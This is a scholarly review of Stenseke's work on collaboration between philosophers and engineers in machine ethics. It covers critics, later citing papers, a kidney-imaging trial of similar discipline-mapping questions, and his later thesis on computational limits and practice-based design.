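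In *Artificial virtuous agents*, Stenseke (2021) treats virtues as dispositions that a machine could learn. He proposes artificial neural networks that learn from experience, with a reward based on *eudaimonia*, Aristotle's word for flourishing. If designers define flourishing as increasing some moral good, the virtues are whichever traits help the machine to increase it. A robot lifeguard would save a drowning swimmer because it had a courageous disposition, without first working out that it ought to. Stenseke concedes that nobody can give machines human-like rationality, autonomy or consciousness any time soon, and doubts that anyone should. He wants machines that are useful in roles such as doctor's assistant or teacher.

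Some of the conflict between the two papers is verbal. Sparrow denies that machines can be moral in the sense of facing a dilemma as their own or feeling remorse, while Stenseke calls a machine virtuous if it has reliable dispositions to behave well. Both would say that present machines lack the human forms of consciousness and autonomy. The papers also have different aims. Sparrow wants to show that the builders of moral machines have misunderstood ethics, whereas Stenseke wants to show that engineers could implement a theory they have mostly avoided. A reader who recognized these differences could accept most of both papers.

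At least two disagreements would remain even if both sides agreed on definitions. Stenseke suggests that if people are willing to describe a machine as having a character, because of how it behaves and how they relate to it, this could be reason enough to welcome it into the moral community. Sparrow thinks no amount of output could settle whether a machine's remorse was real. In his view, a machine would need an expressive body and a place in people's daily lives to remove the doubt, and he suspects it would then be unclear whether it was still a machine. They also seem to disagree about where to use such systems. Stenseke wants designers to decide role by role, while Sparrow thinks high ethical stakes may be a strong reason to keep AI out.

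The exercise also reveals a weakness in the list. Sparrow and Stenseke would give much the same answer on normative ethics, because both draw on virtue ethics. But Sparrow uses it to explain why a person's life history gives their advice authority, while Stenseke uses it to justify training a network on experience. Their apparent agreement hides one of their deepest differences, since flourishing that a designer specifies as a reward is very different from a good human life.

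Stenseke's list omits the question that would have helped most, which is what a machine must be able to do to count as moral. This eleventh question should probably come first. Stenseke asks what consciousness, autonomy and rationality contribute to "morality" or "moral agency", but never asks researchers what they mean by either term. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, observes that it isn't always clear whether critics such as Sparrow deny only that machines can be full moral agents, or also that they can be functionally moral, the more limited achievement. Asking the question would also make it harder to dismiss Sparrow's paper as moral gatekeeping, because his conclusion about full agency leaves engineers free to build machines that behave better.

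### Trying the tool on a research project

Stenseke reports no trial of his ten topics. The closest thing to one comes from Van Baalen and Boon, the philosophers who gave him the idea. In *Understanding disciplinary perspectives* (2024), they applied a similar list of eight questions to a project on diagnosing kidney cancer with diffusion MRI, a scan that tracks how water moves through tissue. Van Baalen, who coordinated the project, used the questions to describe four disciplines: clinical practice, medical biology, MRI physics, and signal and image processing.

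The four groups' answers on goals fit together. The clinicians wanted to treat patients according to their type of tumour, so they needed the biologists to find tissue properties that distinguish the types. The physicists looked for features of the water's movement that correlate with those properties, and the image specialists worked out how to calculate those features from the signal. The answers on phenomena show why the groups might still have trouble talking to each other. The clinician sees a kidney tumour as a threat to somebody's health, whereas the image specialist works with arrays of numbers.

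Van Baalen and Boon report that the questions were useful in coordinating the project, and they call this initial evidence that researchers can apply them. It is weak evidence that the questions improve collaboration, since one of the people who devised them also used them and judged the outcome. Van Baalen and Boon say that testing whether the questions reduce barriers would require training other experts to use them. They have also built the questions into a course for students, where early findings were encouraging, but that research was unfinished when they published.

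Even a clear success in medical imaging might not carry over to moral machines. The four disciplines all wanted a diagnosis, so each could see how its work served the others. A philosopher on the care robot project may be trying to find out whether anyone should build the robot, while the engineer's goal depends on the answer being yes. Van Baalen and Boon also ask what criteria a discipline uses to judge whether knowledge is good enough. Stenseke does not, and his justification topic covers the reasons for doing the research but not the standards for its results. This gap is serious because standards of evidence were one of the four sources of conflict that Brister found between biologists and anthropologists.

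Boon and Van Baalen warned in 2018 that efforts to clear up confused concepts were on the right track but did not address the deeper difficulty of building something new from knowledge that different disciplines produce in different ways. They described their own proposal as "rather programmatic". Stenseke mostly uses the scaffold for clarification, so a team could complete all ten rows and understand one another fully, yet still not know how to design the robot.

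Testing the more modest benefit would take little effort. Van den Brink recommends that scientists hold a workshop on their disciplinary perspectives at the start of a collaboration. There, the philosopher and the engineer could each write down what they expect the other to answer on the ten topics, then compare their guesses with the real answers. If most of the guesses were right, they would have little confusion for the list to remove. If many were wrong, they could repeat the exercise a few months later and compare their results with those of teams that had spent the same time in ordinary discussion, to see whether the list had helped.

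## How has the paper been received, and what did Stenseke later change?

Few researchers have responded to Stenseke's paper in any depth. Nobody seems to have published a trial of his ten topics or a reply to his argument about disciplinary capture. The clearest use of the paper comes from applied linguistics. In *Ethical issues of the use of AI-driven mobile apps for education*, Klimova, Pikhart and Kacetl (2023) searched two databases for articles on AI, education and ethics, examined 46 in full and kept eight, including Stenseke's, although his subject is neither education nor apps.

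Klimova and colleagues adopt Stenseke's summary of the branches of ethics, his distinction between the philosophical and engineering approaches, and his case for collaboration. They don't mention the ten topics, but they approve of the idea behind them, that researchers should understand how other disciplines reach their results.

Klimova and colleagues write that their most significant finding is that collaboration between disciplines and stakeholders is essential, and they count Stenseke's paper among six studies that include it. But Stenseke argued for collaboration without testing it, so his paper isn't evidence that it works. He was also thinking mainly of philosophers and computer scientists, whereas Klimova and colleagues want to involve users, manufacturers and anyone else who comes into contact with AI.

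They also set machine ethics against "human-centred AI", which keeps people in control, and they prefer human control for now. This opposition is misleading, because a care robot that passes every refusal on to a nurse would follow a moral rule and still leave the decision to a person.

### Two later accounts of the divide

*Mind the gap* (2025), by Lamberti, Bombaerts and IJsselsteijn, is about the divide between computer scientists and ethicists who work on moral machines, and it discusses many of the same issues as Stenseke's paper. The publisher's reference list for it in Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, does not include Stenseke's paper.

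Vishwanath and Slavkovik's *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* (2025) examines two projects. Delphi is a model that predicts the moral judgements of people in the United States, and its makers said they relied on the philosophy of John Rawls. The paper reports an objection by Lamberti and colleagues that Delphi's makers left out what "justice" means and requires, although justice is the subject of Rawls's theory. MACHIAVELLI is a benchmark for how language models trade off reward against ethical behaviour in text-based scenarios. It drew a similar complaint, that its makers gave no philosophical justification for their definitions of disutility and power-seeking.

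Stenseke's account of computational simplification lacked cases like these. They don't show disciplinary capture, though, because a team can end up with a poor definition either by ignoring its philosophers or by never consulting any, and critics who look only at the finished system can't tell which happened.

Vishwanath and Slavkovik change Stenseke's picture more. They do not cite the 2022 paper, but they do cite his simulation of virtuous agents, which they consider a small-scale experiment with solid ethical foundations. They distinguish machine ethics, whose researchers try to build ethical theories into AI, from AI alignment, whose researchers try to make AI behave as people intend. One alignment technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a chatbot's alternative answers and their judgements become rewards for training it.

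Alignment has its own philosophy, drawn largely from political theory. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, for example, thinks the task is to choose principles suited to a world where people reasonably disagree about values, rather than to find the true moral theory. For the care robot, a machine ethicist might ask what duties it has towards the woman, while an alignment researcher might ask what patients, relatives and nurses could all accept, and whose views should count if they can't agree.

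Stenseke's survey of machine ethics had included work on aligning AI with human values. If Vishwanath and Slavkovik are right to separate the two, some disagreements about moral machines are between people with the same training. Two engineers might understand each other's code but disagree about where a machine's values should come from, with one programming Kantian rules and the other collecting users' preferences.

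Vishwanath and Slavkovik overstate the contrast between theories and methods when they suggest that AI is arguably utilitarian by design because it maximises an objective or a reward. A robot that earns a point for every promise it keeps also maximises a reward, but few utilitarians would call it utilitarian. Vishwanath and Slavkovik do accept that designers can add norms and constraints. They also think that neither field is closer to securing ethical behaviour from AI, and like Stenseke they want more interdisciplinary work.

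### Does working together help?

There is little evidence on this. In *Making problems*, Moats, Holtrop and colleagues (2025) studied their own team, which had set out in 2020 to map research on AI ethics. Its members came from fields including computer science, philosophy, law, anthropology and sociology. At the end, each member listed the moments when the project changed direction, and they compared their lists. They describe four turning points and attribute each to a clash between ways of working.

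One clash began when Moats admitted that he couldn't make a map that "works" and a colleague asked what he meant. Moats had previously studied controversies on social media, so he was looking for distinct camps, while his colleague was looking for large-scale patterns. Stenseke's list should reveal this sort of hidden difference, but the team discovered it partway through the work and benefited from it. They stopped trying to make the one correct map and decided to use maps to start discussions among AI ethics researchers.

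They then showed their maps to two focus groups of five to seven people. One participant recalled a social scientist who had refused to define shared terms so that everybody could connect with them. The participant said the discussion ended there. Another participant, also a social scientist, was annoyed and replied that unclear terms can be productive. So researchers disagree even about whether to begin with definitions.

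Moats and colleagues' conclusion raises a difficulty for Stenseke's approach, though they were not writing about him. They think that settling meanings in advance may favour disciplines that start from first principles, and that researchers should sometimes provoke disagreements instead of clearing them away. A team that completed all ten topics on its first day might settle too much too early. It could avoid this by discussing a topic only when a dispute arises and treating the answers as provisional.

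Their evidence is limited to the members' own recollections of a project whose success they judged themselves, and they compiled their lists partly to test a theory that progress comes from such clashes. For most of them the project was also a part-time passion without deadlines, and they weren't building a machine. Engineers who have to deliver a care robot on schedule may be less willing to accept confusion, even if it's productive.

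Mussgnug (2026), in *Interdisciplinary research*, has the more basic worry that some collaboration may reinforce the problem it is meant to solve. Researchers often try to make applied AI more ethical by importing norms and methods from established disciplines such as medicine. This makes sense only if applied AI is a separate field, and Mussgnug thinks that separation let its practitioners ignore those norms in the first place.

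Educational AI is the main example. Developers often treated the data they could predict as if it were learning itself. Critics urged them to adopt educational science's methods for checking whether a measure captures what it is meant to measure. Many developers did, but they concentrated on the parts they could turn into statistical tests and often neglected the social and personal side of learning. The borrowed methods also helped the field look like a legitimate discipline of its own.

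Mussgnug's argument also applies to machine ethics, though it doesn't cite Stenseke. If a care robot is simply a new tool for nursing, its makers already have to respect nursing's rules about patients who refuse medicine, and they may never need to ask which moral theory to program. But those rules depend on the nurse being able to tell whether a patient is confused. Someone still has to decide what to do with a robot that can't, and Stenseke's philosopher and engineer would be useful for that. Mussgnug accepts that established methods would need adjusting for AI. The educational example is also better evidence that borrowing can be shallow than that it keeps a field isolated, since developers might have been just as isolated without borrowing.

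Mussgnug leaves three responses open: to stop describing applied AI as a separate discipline, to reform it so that it no longer is one, or to accept the separation and look for better ways to collaborate. Only the third leaves Stenseke's approach largely intact.

### Stenseke's move from theories to practices

The most searching criticism of the 2022 paper may be Stenseke's own. In his 2025 thesis, he traces the paper to a conflict within himself. He started in 2020 wanting to build things because he was tired of philosophical debates that seemed to go in circles. Four years later, he still hadn't made it to the robot lab ten metres from his office, and he was back in the debates. A commentator on a draft noticed "something of a plot twist" after the third of the seven papers, where optimism about building moral machines turns to doubt. Stenseke agrees, and adds that parts of the fourth and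 seventh papers could serve as criticisms of the earlier ones.

Stenseke keeps the proposal that "can" and "ought" should constrain each other, and gives a new argument for it. He thinks nobody can properly judge whether moral machines are desirable without a concrete idea of what they would be like, so developing some of them is a necessary step. He makes an exception for inventions so dangerous that the idea alone is reason enough to oppose them. The argument is a better justification for prototypes than for products. It also lets engineers start before other researchers, and the social scientists in Brister's case study had complained about being invited late.

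Stenseke also answers van Wynsberghe and Robbins, whose criticisms he reported but did not answer in 2022. He agrees with much of their criticism of the reasons for building moral machines, but suggests that they are criticizing machines based on ethical theory alone. Their objections might therefore not apply to designers who also consider how people actually reason, feel and live together.

Stenseke's idea of "can" has become more exact. In 2022 it mostly meant what engineers could feasibly build. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) examines how much time, memory and other resources a machine would need to solve a moral problem. He introduces the question with a salad bar. Two delicious ingredients may taste awful together, so rating each one separately won't identify the best salad. The only sure method is to consider every combination, and *n* ingredients give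 2ⁿ − 1 of them. For 30 ingredients that is 1,073,741,823 salads, which would take about 34 years at one per second, and for 40 ingredients it would take about 35,000 years.

A care robot would face the same difficulty if it had to find the best combination of 30 possible measures, some of which undermine others. Stenseke finds similar obstacles in consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. People have limited time and memory too, so this doesn't show that machines would do worse than people. But no engineer can supply a robot that always does what is best, so a philosopher who wants one has to work out with the engineer what would be good enough, which is a clear case of "can" informing "ought".

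The larger revision concerns "ought". In the fourth paper of the thesis, *The use and abuse of normative ethics for moral machines*, Stenseke argues that designers are not justified in using a normative theory as a recipe. Applying a theory well takes abilities that he thinks machines currently lack, including human-level autonomy, higher-order rationality and flexibility about norms. For example, a robot designed to maximise well-being may act on an absurd result that a nurse with the same theory can notice and reject.

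Stenseke concludes only that machines lack these abilities at present, and he wants designers to keep trying from a different starting point. His conclusion is more modest than moral gatekeeping, though the argument looks a little like it.

He wants them to start with the human practice that the machine will serve. For the care robot, this would mean learning how nurses, patients and families already deal with refused medicine, including details with no obvious moral content, such as the time of the medicine round. Stenseke calls this developing machines "bottom-up", but machine ethicists already use that term for systems that learn how to act, and he uses it that way elsewhere in the thesis. A designer who studied a ward for a year and then wrote fixed rules for the robot would be working bottom-up in the first sense and top-down in the second. His 2022 paper discusses the trouble that this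 kind of ambiguity can cause.

Starting from practice also disrupts the paper's division of labour between moral philosophy and computer science, because what the robot ought to do then depends partly on things that nurses and patients know but philosophers and computer scientists don't. Stenseke says in the thesis that no single theory or discipline has all the answers, and he looks to biology, psychology and sociology for some of them. None of the ten topics covers where the machine will work or who understands that setting.

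Sedlakova (2026), in *What ethical AI and robots could mean*, reaches a similar position without citing Stenseke. Sedlakova wants interdisciplinary teams to begin with a specific use and the norms of its setting, and to include both people who know the setting and people who will use the system. In psychotherapy, for example, a team would ask whether a chatbot supports trust, honesty and responsibility between people, rather than whether it is empathetic. In this opinion article, Sedlakova argues for starting from practice but gives no evidence that teams who do so build better machines.

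Practices can also be bad. If busy staff in a care home routinely wear residents down until they take their pills, a robot that fits in well will do the same. Criticising the habit requires a standard that doesn't simply come from what the staff already do, and normative theory is an obvious source. Stenseke can accept this, because his objection is to using theories as recipes. The philosopher on the team would then spend less time choosing a theory for the robot and more time questioning the practice it will join.

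The seventh paper, still an unpublished manuscript when Stenseke submitted the thesis, takes a similar approach to moral agency. He tries to connect accounts based on capacities, such as rationality, autonomy and consciousness, with accounts based on how people treat one another in practice, and he thinks these capacities and practices shape each other. Parents, for example, hold a child responsible for small things before she fully understands responsibility, which helps her develop the understanding that makes it fair to expect more of her. It is much less clear that this could happen with a care robot, because nurses might rely on it more and more without the robot understanding anything.

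This brings Stenseke closer to Behdadi and Munthe's interest in practices, though he keeps the contested concepts. It also makes the first three of his ten topics harder to answer, because what morality requires may differ for a child, a nurse and a care robot.
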